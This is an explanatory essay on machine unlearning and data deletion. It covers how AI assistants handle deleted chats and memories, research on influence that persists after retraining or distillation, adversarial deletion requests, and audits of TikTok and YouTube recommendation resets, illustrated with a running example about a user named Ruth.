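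She tested DeLLM on 100 invented people with ten personal facts each, asking it to delete one fact per person. With OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-nano model, correct answers about the deleted facts fell from 100 to 2.5 per cent, while answers about three other facts per person all stayed correct. With an ordinary conversation memory, the same model still answered 96 per cent of questions about the deleted facts correctly, even though the user had asked it to delete them.

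On longer facts about fictional authors, DeLLM's accuracy on the deleted facts fell from 95 to 27.5 per cent. A model with no memory scored 32.5 per cent by guessing, so DeLLM's remaining correct answers do not suggest that deletion partly failed. Ohrimenko checked DeLLM's remaining messages by hand and found none that contained the answers.

A simpler method is to delete every message that resembles the one the user wants deleted. In a test on 20 of the invented people, this method matched DeLLM's deletion rate only when resemblance was defined very loosely. That loose definition made it delete so many unrelated messages that accuracy on the facts the users wanted to keep fell from 100 to 25.8 per cent.

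Showing the model fewer messages can also make its answers less accurate. DeLLM correctly answered 79 per cent of questions about 100 long conversations, compared with 84 per cent for a model that received each whole conversation. On the longer set of facts about authors, though, DeLLM did better, with 89 per cent against 68.

DeLLM stops the assistant from using messages by removing them from the database or marking them so that the model no longer receives them. Unlike Linera, it does not make old backups unreadable. Ohrimenko's tests covered messages and replies, not memory summaries, though she suggests recording each summary's sources and rewriting the summary when one of them is deleted.

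Neither system automatically connects two statements that a user makes independently. A user who deletes "I live in Paris" may have written elsewhere that he runs beside the Seine. DeLLM could show him possible matches and let him choose what else to delete, which would be safer than guessing.

### What the leading assistants do when a user deletes a chat

ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not automatically delete a memory saved from it. To remove the information, a user would have to delete both, and also check the memory summary, other chats, uploaded files and any connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

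ChatGPT also offers a "Don't mention this again" option, which makes the assistant less likely to bring something up but does not delete the source. If Ruth has left the model-improvement setting on, OpenAI may also use her chats and remembered information to improve its models. Removing any influence on the models' parameters is then a separate task from deleting the data.

Anthropic's Claude used to remove its memories of a conversation automatically when the user deleted it, but now leaves the user to delete them. Under the older system, which some business customers still have, Claude updates its summary of past chats within 24 hours to exclude the deleted conversation. The current system saves memories as separate topics during the chat. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that deleting a conversation does not remove the memories made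 from it, but users can view and delete each topic themselves. By default, Claude does not save sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics, so users should have fewer of those to delete later.

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* gives simpler instructions, telling users to delete a past chat if they want Gemini to stop using information from it for personalisation. But if a user has asked Gemini to save instructions, those stay until the user deletes them. If human reviewers have already examined a chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

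Microsoft says that completely removing something Copilot has remembered takes two steps. The user deletes the saved memory, then turns off the chat history setting, which deletes all the inferences Copilot has drawn from past conversations, not only the unwanted one. If the user turns the setting back on within 30 days, Copilot restores the inferences. A user who keeps the setting on can ask Copilot not to use a particular detail, but this only suppresses the detail and does not delete it.

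## Effects passed on to later data, other models and past decisions

Rewriting a summary from the remaining messages works only if those messages would have been the same without the deleted one. In a recommender that keeps learning, much of the remaining data would have been different, because what users click on depends on what the model has learned from other users. Ruth's viewing led the recommender to put betting videos in Nadia's feed, and Nadia's clicks on them stay in the training data after Ruth leaves. Retraining on that data therefore doesn't produce the model that would have existed without any exposure to Ruth's data.

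The size of the gap depends on how strongly a model shapes the data it later learns from. Nobody can measure this influence on a live video app, but researchers can measure it for robots in a simulator, where they can rerun past events.

### Forgotten behaviour that returns

*When Unlearning Fails* (Ding, Huang and Dong, 2026) studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Five simulated participants used federated learning to train a shared model on ten tasks from a standard benchmark. Each participant started with recorded demonstrations. In every round, it attempted tasks with the current model and added the successful attempts to its training data.

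After five rounds, the researchers requested the deletion of a chosen set of recordings, one participant's data or the recordings of one task. The network then continued learning for eight more rounds. They compared retraining from scratch, five recent unlearning methods and their own method, MUTE. They also trained a never-exposed reference, which used neither the deleted data nor anything collected by a model that had learned from it.

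The main measure is the influence regeneration rate. It is the rate at which the model reproduced the deleted behaviour in each of the eight rounds, divided by the rate before the deletion request and averaged over the rounds. A score of 0 means the behaviour did not return, and 1 means it returned in full. MiniVLA has one billion parameters and π0 has three billion.

| Model and request | Retrained | MUTE | Never-exposed reference |
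|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA, set of recordings | 0.931 | 0.317 | 0.623 |
| MiniVLA, one participant | 0.802 | 0.118 | 0.160 |
| MiniVLA, one task | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| π0, set of recordings | 0.645 | 0.401 | 0.443 |
| π0, one participant | 0.619 | 0.150 | 0.177 |
| π0, one task | 0.810 | 0.068 | 0.105 |

When the deletion request covered one task, the retrained MiniVLA again performed that task as often as before, while a reference model never exposed to the deleted recordings did not perform it at all. In a further test, the researchers traced the cause to attempts made by models that had learned from those recordings. With only a fifth of these attempts kept in the training data, the retrained model still scored 0.989. When the researchers used attempts that the reference model had made from the same starting positions, the score stayed at zero.

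In the first row, the never-exposed reference scored 0.623, presumably because other recordings taught it much the same behaviour. The measure therefore doesn't isolate residual influence, and the right target is the reference's score rather than zero. Retraining was 0.308 above the reference and MUTE was 0.306 below it, so MUTE missed by about as much and suppressed something the model would have learned anyway. In the other five rows, MUTE came within 0.042 of the reference, while retraining was between 0.202 and 1.000 too high.

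Membership inference would not have detected the problem. For the request covering one participant, the attack on the retrained MiniVLA had an AUC of 0.479, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing, although the behaviour had returned at 0.802 of its old rate. The attack tests whether a model was trained on the deleted recordings, and the retrained model was not.

### How quickly influence fades

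MUTE first estimates how far the deleted data's influence has spread. It gives the model an influence score, g, which starts at 1 in the round when that data first enters training. After each update the score becomes

g′ = (1 − β)g + βd

where β is the relative size of the update and d is the average score of the data used in it. A recording made with a model whose score is g gets a score of ηg. The shaping factor, η, stands for how strongly the model determines what ends up in the recording.

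Suppose β is 0.5 and η is 0.6. If all the data in each update comes from the current model, d is 0.6g and the new score is 0.5g + 0.3g = 0.8g, so influence falls by a fifth per round. If none of the data comes from an affected model, d is 0 and influence falls by half per round. After five rounds, 33 per cent of the influence remains in the first case and 3 per cent in the second. A video app is probably closer to the first case, since people mostly watch what the feed offers, although searches and links from friends bring in some independent data.

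MUTE uses these scores to decide which recordings to quarantine, or leave out of training. It also trains the model away from the deleted behaviour with NPO, one of the methods from the language-model tests, and blocks later updates that would move the parameters back. Quarantine was essential, because without it the regeneration rates rose to between 0.67 and 0.78.

The quarantine is very broad. Ding and colleagues set the threshold at 0.15. In the example where influence falls by a fifth per round, every recording made with the first seven versions of the model exceeds that threshold, whoever made it. In the experiment, MUTE likewise quarantined almost everything collected after the deleted data entered training. Its scores were nearly useless for identifying the affected recordings, with an AUC of 0.51. This is because they depend on which version of the model made a recording, not on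 what the recording contains. A test that examined each recording individually reached an AUC of 0.80.

Discarding so much data reduced MiniVLA's performance. After the request covering one participant, it succeeded at 40.5 per cent of its attempts at the retained tasks with MUTE, compared with 56.2 per cent after retraining. A video app that did the same would set aside nearly everything all its users had done since March because Ruth left. If it received thousands of deletion requests a week, it would soon have almost nothing to train on.

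The problem may also be less severe for Nadia than for robots, because a robot's recording consists entirely of movements the model chose, whereas Nadia decides whether to click. The researchers didn't measure η even for robots. They used 0.6 because it was the smallest value that kept a deleted task from returning.

### Replaying history without one person

*Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) describes this kind of deletion as removing one operation from the middle of a sequence whose order matters, a problem that computer scientists studied before machine unlearning existed. In *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2026) solve a version of this problem exactly. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and observing the rewards. In their version, the program makes recommendations to one user at a time, records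 the responses and updates itself before the next user arrives.

Their guarantee covers the whole sequence of models. After Ruth's deletion, every possible sequence must have the same probability as if a dummy user with neutral responses had taken her place from the start. Retraining on the retained records can't guarantee this, because it doesn't account for later users seeing different recommendations and responding differently.

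The method keeps running totals of users' responses and adds random noise to them, and the program learns only from the noisy totals. Suppose four users, including Ruth, watched a type of video for 50 minutes in total, the noise has a standard deviation of 100, and the noisy total came out at 60. Ruth's share was 9 minutes, so the true total without her is 41. The method compares how likely a noisy total of 60 is in each case:

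exp(−(60 − 41)² / 20,000) ÷ exp(−(60 − 50)² / 20,000) ≈ 0.987

The method keeps the 60 with a probability of 98.7 per cent. In that case, the program would have made the same recommendations to everyone who came later, so their responses can stay as they are. Otherwise, the method replaces the 60 with 31, its mirror image around the midpoint of 41 and 50, and the program learns again from that point on. These probabilities make the result exact, even though the method usually changes none of the data the program learned from.

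Noise of this size would ruin a total for four people, but it hardly matters in a total for a million. The program is ρ-stable if replacing one user changes the probability of any outcome by at most ρ. With T users, the chance that a deletion forces the program to relearn is

ρ√(2 log₂ T)

which is about 6 per cent for a million users and a ρ of 0.01. A smaller ρ makes relearning rarer but requires more noise, so the program makes more poor recommendations while it learns.

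Most real recommenders don't meet the proof's assumptions. The program must list every situation and action in a table. If a situation consists of the last three items a user chose from a catalogue of 1,000, the table already needs a billion rows. The proof also assumes that all users respond to the same recommendation in the same situation with the same probabilities, so two users such as Ruth and Nadia can't differ in their tastes. Storage grows in proportion to the number of users.

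The hardest assumption to satisfy is that, when the method has to relearn from some point, it can get later users' responses to the new recommendations. A simulator can supply them, but Nadia can't say what she would have clicked in April if her feed had been different. Nguyen-Tang and Arora also assume that the timing of a deletion request doesn't depend on the program, though people often leave a service because of what it shows them.

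### People who leave because of the model

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Offline Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, study how a program should choose the best of several options from a fixed log of past rewards. They similarly assume that deletion requests are unrelated to those rewards. But suppose four people rate a tipster's channel on an app 5, 5, 1 and 1, for an average of 3, and the two who gave it a 1 then delete their data. Even if the app removes their ratings perfectly, the average rises to 5 and the app recommends the channel to more people.

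Such requests can also break a proof of exact unlearning. The example in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* uses sharding with three models, and every training record appears twice. Each model can answer only for records it was trained on, and the majority decides. For about two thirds of the records, the two copies go to different models, so two of the three can answer and the vote is correct.

Now suppose that each person objects and deletes both copies of their record if the app gets it right. In every remaining pair, both copies went to the same model, which the other two always outvote, so the app gets all the remaining records wrong. Retraining from scratch would divide these records among the models again and get about two thirds of them right. The app's models are therefore very different from retrained ones, even though it followed the sharding procedure correctly.

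The researchers found the same weakness in real image classifiers when outsiders could inspect the model for each shard. To guess which shard held each image, the researchers looked for the model most confident about it. They then deleted images from half the shards and could tell the resulting models apart from fully retrained ones. Their remedy applies differential privacy to the app's random choices, so that its outputs reveal little about how it divided the data. The proof guarantees no useful protection at realistic settings, but in the experiments modest noise during training stopped this particular attack.

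Full retraining avoids that failure because it makes its random choices again. But it can still reveal a deleted record. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) shows this with four numbers. In a version of their example, a service publishes the sum of three people's scores. Two of the scores are −2 and 2, and Ruth's is either −1 or 1. Everyone whose score has the same sign as the sum then leaves.

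| Ruth's score | First sum | Scores deleted | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −2 and −1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | −2 |

The service recalculated the sum correctly from the remaining data, but Ruth's deleted score had affected who else left. An observer who knows how people react can therefore work out her score from the new sum alone, without having seen the first sum or the requests.

People rarely react so predictably, and in the paper's theorems the attacker can design the reactions. But a milder version could happen if a published model reveals that one member of a small community was in the training data. Others in that community may then delete their data too, and their absence from the next model would hint that the first person belonged to the community.

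Chourasia and Shah therefore propose comparing the altered model with one that depends on neither the deleted record nor any request it influenced. They prove that a service can't meet this standard unless it also limits what its models reveal about the people who stay, because those revelations are how Ruth's record affects other people's decisions. The limits add up:

total ε = ε for deleted records + p × (ε for remaining records)

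where p is the number of published models that people could see before making their requests. This ε comes from a variant of differential privacy. If both values on the right are 0.1 and people have seen ten models, the total is 1.1. The researchers' own method adapts the one by Neel and colleagues, adding noise at every training step. The noise protects the people who stay and also helps to erase those who left.

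Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, measured how much well-chosen deletions can reduce a model's accuracy. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 photographs, deleted 9,000 of them in batches of 1,000 and retrained it from scratch each time. After random deletions, accuracy was 83.2 per cent. When they deleted the photographs that seemed to contribute most to accuracy, in an order fixed at the start, it was 81.6 per cent. When they recalculated the order as the deletions went on, it fell to 62.7 per cent.

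The researchers prove that leavers who know the whole dataset and have unlimited computing power can do as well by planning ahead as by watching the model, because full retraining depends only on which records remain. The large drop doesn't show that watching the model gives leavers an inherent advantage, since the fixed order was a poor plan.

Sharing information gives people more power over a model when they delete data. In one simple case, the training data covers two equally common types of video, and the model fails on a type only if every example of it is deleted. People can delete half the expected number of examples. They can eliminate one type about three quarters of the time if they know which type happens to have fewer examples, and half the time if they have to guess.

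These results concern accuracy, not privacy, but they are relevant to how researchers test unlearning. Many tests delete records at random, which probably understates the effect on accuracy when a campaign persuades one group of users to leave together. One approximate method, SCRUB, lost little or no accuracy under most of the same deletions. It trains a copy of the old model to behave like the original except on the deleted data. This training could make SCRUB robust, or the copy could have kept what the original learned from the deleted photographs. An accuracy test can't distinguish between these explanations.

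### Models trained on another model's outputs

Companies often train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" model, a process known as distillation. In the matrix factorisation example, Ruth's viewing raised Nadia's score for a betting video from 0.22 to 0.277. If the app trains an advertising model to reproduce the recommender's scores, it learns the raised score of 0.277. Retraining the recommender without Ruth's rows doesn't change the advertising model, and a search of the advertising model's training data would find none of her rows to remove.

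Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found in *Students Parrot Their Teachers* that distillation provides only limited privacy protection, although some researchers have recommended it because the student never uses the original records. Their membership inference attacks on students could identify records from the teacher's training data. The attacks could succeed even without testing the student on those records, by using other inputs whose predictions the records had strongly influenced. They worked best when the teacher and student had similar training data, or when the attacker could plant data in the teacher's training set.

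*Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar leak in a newer form of distillation. The student writes its own answers, and the teacher, which also receives private records, supplies the probabilities for each next word. A common test, which measures how well the student predicts a fixed reference answer, often found little sign of the records. The researchers instead had the student write new answers and compared the probability it gave each word with the highest probability from a set of reference models trained without the records. This revealed records that the common test had missed.

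A model trained on a teacher's outputs can pick up a trait that doesn't appear in them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which Cloud and colleagues gave a language model an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers alone. The second model sometimes showed the same preference, naming cats as its favourite animal and giving replies such as "Purrfect!". They found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Another group found it in Google's Gemma 3.

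Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. The title of the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model by training a small add-on instead of all its parameters. The experiments also tested broad traits rather than personal data, so they don't show that a teacher could pass a fact about Ruth to a student through a list of numbers. But they show that a company can't rule out inherited influence just by searching the teacher's outputs for names and keywords. It would need a record of which models it had trained on which outputs, so that it could rebuild the students after retraining the teacher.

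### Decisions that outlast the model

Suppose Ruth applied for a loan in April, and the lender bought the label "likely gambler" and turned her down. By June the app has deleted her history and retrained its models, but the refusal stands. She may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and the next lender may ask whether anyone has refused her credit.

Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) study such lasting consequences in *The Algorithmic Imprint* through the 2020 grading of A-levels, the British school-leaving exams that students also take in many other countries. An algorithm adjusted the grades, and students across the United Kingdom protested. According to *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), the exam boards then replaced the algorithm's grades worldwide with grades based on teachers' assessments. A corrected grade can't by itself restore a university place that has since gone to someone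 else.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* examined cases in which organisations abandoned algorithms already in use. In most of these cases, the organisation did not reconsider the decisions it had made with the algorithm. Some organisations offered compensation or an apology, but none made amends for psychological harm or damage to relationships.

Staff can also keep habits they learned from a model, and retraining the model doesn't change those habits. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that staff may go on using a withdrawn system's categories and cut-off scores as informal good practice, and may keep citing its reasoning to avoid blame. A loan officer who has spent two years watching a system reject people labelled as gamblers could continue to reject them after it is withdrawn.

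The most serious harms described in *AI Debris* come from the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of an algorithm's risk scores. The accusations drove families into debt and bankruptcy, and indirectly led youth-protection services to remove children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases. Deleting the data and the algorithm could not undo these harms.

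Deletion can make a past decision harder to correct. The exam boards could issue new grades because they still had records of the old ones and could use teachers' assessments instead. If the lender deletes the label along with the rest of Ruth's application, she loses the evidence that a few weeks of betting videos led to the refusal. She might do better to challenge the decision first and ask for deletion afterwards.

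## Why the same inferences can return after a reset

Ruth may still want a feed without betting in it, even though changing her feed won't reverse the lender's refusal. Some services offer a reset, which clears the stored state that personalises the service for one user but leaves the shared model unchanged. Ruth resets her feed in June. For a day or two it shows her dance routines and dogs, and then the betting tipsters return.

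The reset may have missed or merely hidden something the app had stored about Ruth since March. Or the app may have cleared everything and then made the same inference again from what she did next. She would see the same feed either way, but more thorough deletion would help only if the app had kept something.

### What a reset clears

A complete reset would delete Ruth's watch history, the features calculated from it and interest labels such as "likely gambler". It would also return her embedding to a starting value. The service would keep anything it doesn't count as viewing history, such as the accounts she follows, her type of phone and her country.

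Instagram's reset covers recommendations in Explore, Reels and the main feed. According to Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset*, the app then starts to personalise again from the content and accounts a user interacts with. Users can review the accounts they follow during the reset, and any they don't unfollow will stay. When Meta was testing the tool, Fortune (2024) reported that it would not delete users' data or change how the company serves adverts. Webwise, an Irish online-safety service, also tells parents that the reset leaves adverts unchanged. Bookmakers' adverts could therefore keep reaching Ruth after her recommended videos had changed.

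TikTok launched its refresh tool in March 2023. Grover and Wang, two of the company's product heads, wrote that it shows users a feed "as if they just signed up for TikTok". Users keep the accounts they follow and settings such as filters for particular hashtags.

Neither company says in its announcement whether it deletes the old embedding and interest labels or only stops using them for recommendations, or what happens to a user's earlier "Not interested" clicks. If a reset clears those clicks too, the app loses its record that Ruth asked for fewer betting videos as well as its record that she once watched them. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) cleared all activity on their test accounts after each run. This also cancelled the accounts' "Not interested" clicks.

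Other signals may also survive a reset. TikTok (2023) lists language, country and device type among the inputs to its feed, though it gives them less weight than a user's own actions. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, lists the device platform, other people's reactions to a post, and the time a viewer has spent on an author over the past 84 days. If Ruth last watched a tipster on 15 May, an 84-day total would include that viewing until early August unless the reset cleared it. Meta doesn't say there whether it does.

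The accounts a user follows may matter more than any of these. Audits of TikTok from 2021 and 2022 suggested that following an account had the strongest effect on the feed. *Algorithmic Audits on TikTok* reports that when KInIT, a Slovak research institute, repeated the work, watching videos for longer had the largest effect. If a service gives follows a lot of weight, a reset that keeps them will leave the user with a feed that still differs from a new account's.

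### How three habits restore an inference

Suppose 2 per cent of an app's users gamble heavily. Half of these gamblers, but only a tenth of other users, have each of three habits: watching match highlights after midnight, following football pundits and opening the app at half-time. Suppose also that the habits are independent within each group, so a gambler who has one of them is no more likely than other gamblers to have another.

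Out of 10,000 users, 200 gamble and 9,800 don't. The number of gamblers with all three habits is 200 × 0.5³ = 25, and the number of other users with all three is 9,800 × 0.1³ = 9.8. The chance that a user with all three habits gambles is

25 / (25 + 9.8) ≈ 72%

The estimate starts at 2 per cent and rises to 9 per cent with one habit, 34 per cent with two and 72 per cent with three. Ruth could show all three habits within a day of her reset without watching any betting videos.

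Real habits overlap, which weakens the evidence. If everyone who follows pundits and watches late highlights also opens the app at half-time, the third habit adds nothing and the estimate stays at 34 per cent. But a real app can draw on far more than three habits. Even with an estimate of 72 per cent, the label is wrong for 28 of every 100 people who get it.

Ruth's old data makes almost no difference to this calculation. Suppose the app has a million users, 20,000 of them gamblers, and Ruth was a gambler with all three habits. Without her records, the share of gamblers with each habit falls from 50 to 49.9975 per cent, and the estimate for the next person with all three habits falls from 71.839 to 71.835 per cent. If half the gamblers, chosen at random, deleted their data, the habits would still be five times as common among the remaining gamblers as among other users. Known gamblers would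 fall from 2 to about 1 per cent of users, and the estimate would fall to 56 per cent.

The same thing can happen in a recommender that never uses the word "gambler". Suppose the reset sets Ruth's vector to (0, 0), so every video's predicted score for her is zero. She then watches a video of match highlights to the end, and that video's vector is (0.8, 0.5). With the update rule and learning rate from the earlier example, her vector becomes (0.08, 0.05). The betting video she watched in March still has the vector (0.26, 0.43), so its score for her rises to 0.042. The score of a cooking video with the vector (−0.5, 0.6) drops to −0.01.

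If Ruth had never watched the betting video, its vector would have been (0.2, 0.4) and its score would now be 0.036. About 85 per cent of the new score therefore comes from other viewers' data. Full retraining without Ruth's data would remove only the remaining 15 per cent.

### Separating stored data from new inferences

Researchers can test whether a service has kept old data about a user by measuring the feed before the account provides any new evidence, or by comparing two accounts with the same recent activity but different histories. They can also use new accounts to measure how quickly the service can infer an interest without any earlier data.

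*Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (2026) describes an experiment in which bots with new accounts and assigned interests watched TikTok's main feed. The app strongly amplified videos that matched those interests, typically within the first 200 videos, which would take just over an hour to watch at 20 seconds each. The more TikTok amplified an interest, the fewer different hashtags the bots encountered.

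How quickly an inference returns depends on the subject. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 accounts on TikTok's website. The feed adapted much more strongly to an interest in cooking than to an interest in flat-earth theories, vaccination or climate change, though US politics was an exception. An interest in recipes might therefore come back sooner after a reset than an interest in conspiracy theories. The study did not include gambling.

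### Rejecting a topic on TikTok

Kaplan and colleagues tested what happens when someone tries to remove an interest from an account. They trained accounts on cooking, fitness and sports betting. In the main feed of the account trained on cooking, 89 of 200 videos were about cooking, compared with 17 for an untrained account. For fitness, the figures were 76 and 3.

They then made copies of the trained accounts. Some copies skipped every video. Others watched the videos on the topic and marked each one "Not Interested", which TikTok puts in the share menu or behind a long press. In a preliminary test, cooking made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for copies that kept watching it, 16 per cent for copies that skipped it and 4.75 per cent for copies that marked it. The last figure was not statistically distinguishable from an untrained account's.

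The main experiment had 15 runs, five for each topic. In ten of them, marking videos reduced videos on the topic significantly more than skipping them did. After 200 videos, half of the copies stopped rejecting the topic and watched it again whenever it appeared. The researchers counted a relapse when such a copy received significantly more videos on the topic than one that was still rejecting it.

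| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after marking "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

According to Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?*, rejected topics could begin to reappear within minutes of an account's last use of the "Not Interested" button. TikTok had not replied to the university's request for comment before the article came out.

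A relapse doesn't prove that TikTok had kept the old interest. The relapsing accounts were watching the topic again, which gave TikTok new evidence, while the accounts they were compared with were still rejecting it. There was no comparison with an account that had no history of the topic and started watching it at the same moment. If that account's feed filled with the topic just as fast, new inference could explain the whole relapse.

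However, the difference between the two columns suggests that TikTok had kept some effect of the "Not Interested" clicks. In the last stage, all the relapsing accounts followed the same rule, but those that had earlier skipped the topic relapsed in 11 of 15 runs, while those that had marked it "Not Interested" relapsed in five. If Ruth's reset cleared that effect, she could end up with more betting videos than if she had not reset her account and had kept using the button.

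Betting returned less often than the other topics, possibly in part because TikTok restricts gambling content. The scarcity of betting videos alone can't explain the difference, since fitness videos were just as scarce in an untrained account's feed. Unlike most people, the bots never developed a new interest to replace the one they rejected.

### Deleting a watch history on YouTube

An older YouTube experiment isolates stored data better. In August 2022, Liu and colleagues ran 140 automated accounts, 139 of which finished. Each account watched 40 videos on one political or religious topic, for up to 30 minutes each, and then repeated a single action 40 times. For one group, that action was deleting the most recent video from its watch history.

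The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on each account's homepage before and after those 40 actions. The table shows the share of recommendations that were on the topic.

| Repeated action | Alt-right | Antitheism | Political left | Political right | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refreshed the page only | 20% → 22% | 32% → 38% | 20% → 34% | 32% → 42% | +32% |
| Deleted videos from history | 20% → 0% | 32% → 24% | 30% → 0% | 24% → 4% | −77% |
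| Clicked "Not interested" | 18% → 0% | 42% → 2% | 28% → 10% | 26% → 2% | −88% |
| Clicked "Don't recommend channel" | 28% → 10% | 44% → 22% | 30% → 16% | 36% → 24% | −49% |
| Watched neutral news | 12% → 8% | 34% → 22% | 32% → 18% | 26% → 16% | −38% |

The accounts that deleted their history watched nothing new, so new viewing can't explain whatever remained. For three topics, the share fell below its level before the accounts had watched anything. For antitheism it stayed at 24 per cent, compared with 11 per cent at the start. YouTube may have stored that interest somewhere other than in the watch history. But each figure in the table comes from five accounts and about 50 recommendations, so 24 per cent is only about 12 videos.

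"Not interested" worked better on average than deletion, perhaps because it added a signal against the topic, whereas deletion only removed a signal in favour of it. "Don't recommend channel" mostly removed the channels it was used on and left others on the same topic. No action significantly changed the recommendations shown beside a playing video, presumably because those depend mainly on that video.

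Many people don't know these controls exist. Liu and colleagues estimated from 274 usable survey responses that 51 per cent of adult YouTube users in the United States knew they could delete videos from their history, and 56 per cent knew about "Not interested".

### How many new videos outweigh the old ones

In early 2023, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues measured how fast YouTube's recommendations change when a user's tastes change and nothing is deleted (*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, 2023). They used the viewing histories of real people from a research panel. A bot watched 30 videos from the history of someone who watched a lot of far-right content, then switched to the history of someone with moderate tastes.

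Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate ones. Homepage recommendations became neutral on average after about 30 moderate videos, but still included a few far-right ones after 90.

Other bots watched 120 videos from the far-right viewer's history before they switched to moderate videos. The sidebar adapted just as quickly for them, but the homepage took longer. Both groups had watched the same kind of videos since switching, so the difference must come from the older viewing. This is good evidence that the homepage recommender still used old data, at least when nobody had deleted it.

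The bots packed several months of viewing into two or three days. The experiment therefore shows how many new videos it takes to outweigh old ones, but not whether old viewing also loses influence as weeks pass. The second question matters for totals that cover a limited period, such as Instagram's 84-day total.

### The missing test of a full reset

No independent study appears to have used the reset tool on TikTok or Instagram and compared the resulting feed with a new account's. Kaplan and colleagues list the refresh among TikTok's controls, but they tested only skipping and "Not Interested".

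The closest thing to such a test comes from Hosseinmardi and colleagues, who cleared the watch history of their YouTube accounts to reuse the accounts. Their first measurements afterwards showed no sign of the topics watched earlier. That is encouraging, but it was a check on their equipment, and they give no figures.

Salvatore Romano of AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, is more sceptical about TikTok. He told the Mozilla Foundation that the refresh deletes nothing from TikTok's servers, and that the app offers new topics for a while before returning to the old ones. The article describes no experiment that supports this. He recommends opening a new account, but even that may not give a completely fresh start. When Kaplan and colleagues created accounts, they reset each simulated phone's advertising ID and the app's stored data in case TikTok used them to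 link new accounts to earlier ones.

Audits of other controls show why a company's own description of a control isn't enough. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025) tested 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers and found 30 unavailable or substantially ineffective. NYU's *Many Child Safety Features on Social Apps Don't Work, Report Finds* reports that 51 of 86 features on four platforms were broken, buried or missing. A test of a reset would also have to measure what the platform's feeds show, which Fairplay did not do.

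The methods for such a test already exist. Kaplan and colleagues found a hidden request that returns an account's next videos without signalling to TikTok that anyone watched or skipped them. A researcher could train an account on betting, reset it, and use this request to fetch its next 200 videos, then fetch 200 for a new account on the same kind of phone in the same country. If the reset account got 20 betting videos and the new account got three, the reset probably left something behind. With several accounts in each group, the researcher could rule out chance.

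Next, both accounts would watch the same football clips. Any increase in betting videos on the new account would have to come from patterns learned from other people, because that account has no betting history. Repeating the measurement a few weeks later would test Romano's claim that old topics come back. But the researcher couldn't tell whether TikTok had deleted the old data or just stopped using it.

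### The dispute over patterns learned from others

Suppose this test shows that Ruth's reset left nothing behind, but her feed fills with betting videos anyway. Researchers disagree about whether she has any further claim against the app.

One side holds that erasure should cover only a person's own contribution. Differential privacy rests on this idea, since it limits how much a result can depend on any one person's data. Dwork and Roth (2014) defend it in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* with the example of a medical study showing that smoking causes cancer. The study may harm a smoker by leading his insurer to raise his premium. But it would have reached the same conclusion without him, so they don't count the harm as a breach of his privacy.

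By this standard, Ruth has no further claim on the app once the estimate has moved from 71.839 to 71.835 per cent. Thousands of other people supplied the rest of the pattern. Letting any one person remove it could destroy knowledge that others contributed and that doctors, for example, might need.

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argue that data protection law gives people far less control over inferences about them than over the data they provide, although the inferences may do more harm. They propose rules for high-risk inferences, which are those that invade someone's privacy or damage their reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is acceptable and relevant for the purpose, and whether the data and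 method are reliable. The person could then challenge an inference they thought unreasonable.

An app that sold the label "likely gambler" to a lender would have to explain why late-night football clips should count against a loan application, and defend a method that is wrong about 28 of every 100 people it labels. It would have to do both whether the pattern came from Ruth's data or from other people's.

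The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff makes a related argument in *Predictive Privacy* (2021). He holds that a company can violate a person's privacy by using data on many other people to predict sensitive information about her without her knowledge or against her will. This applies whether or not the prediction is correct, provided it affects how someone is treated. He also objects to inferring a fact about one person from a statistic about a group. The 72 per cent describes everyone with the three habits, so a lender who treats Ruth as a gambler is acting on a guess as if it were a fact. She also cannot protect herself by refusing to share her data, because the prediction is possible as long as other people are willing to share theirs.

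Defenders of the narrower view can reply that the harm comes from how a company uses the estimate, so the law should restrict the use. A ban on aiming betting adverts at people who seem vulnerable would protect everyone, including people who never make a request. A personal right against an inference could also defeat its purpose, because to avoid labelling Ruth a gambler again, the app would have to keep a note that she had objected to that label, which is close to the information she wanted it to forget. The same estimate could also help her if the app used it to hide bookmakers' promotions from her.

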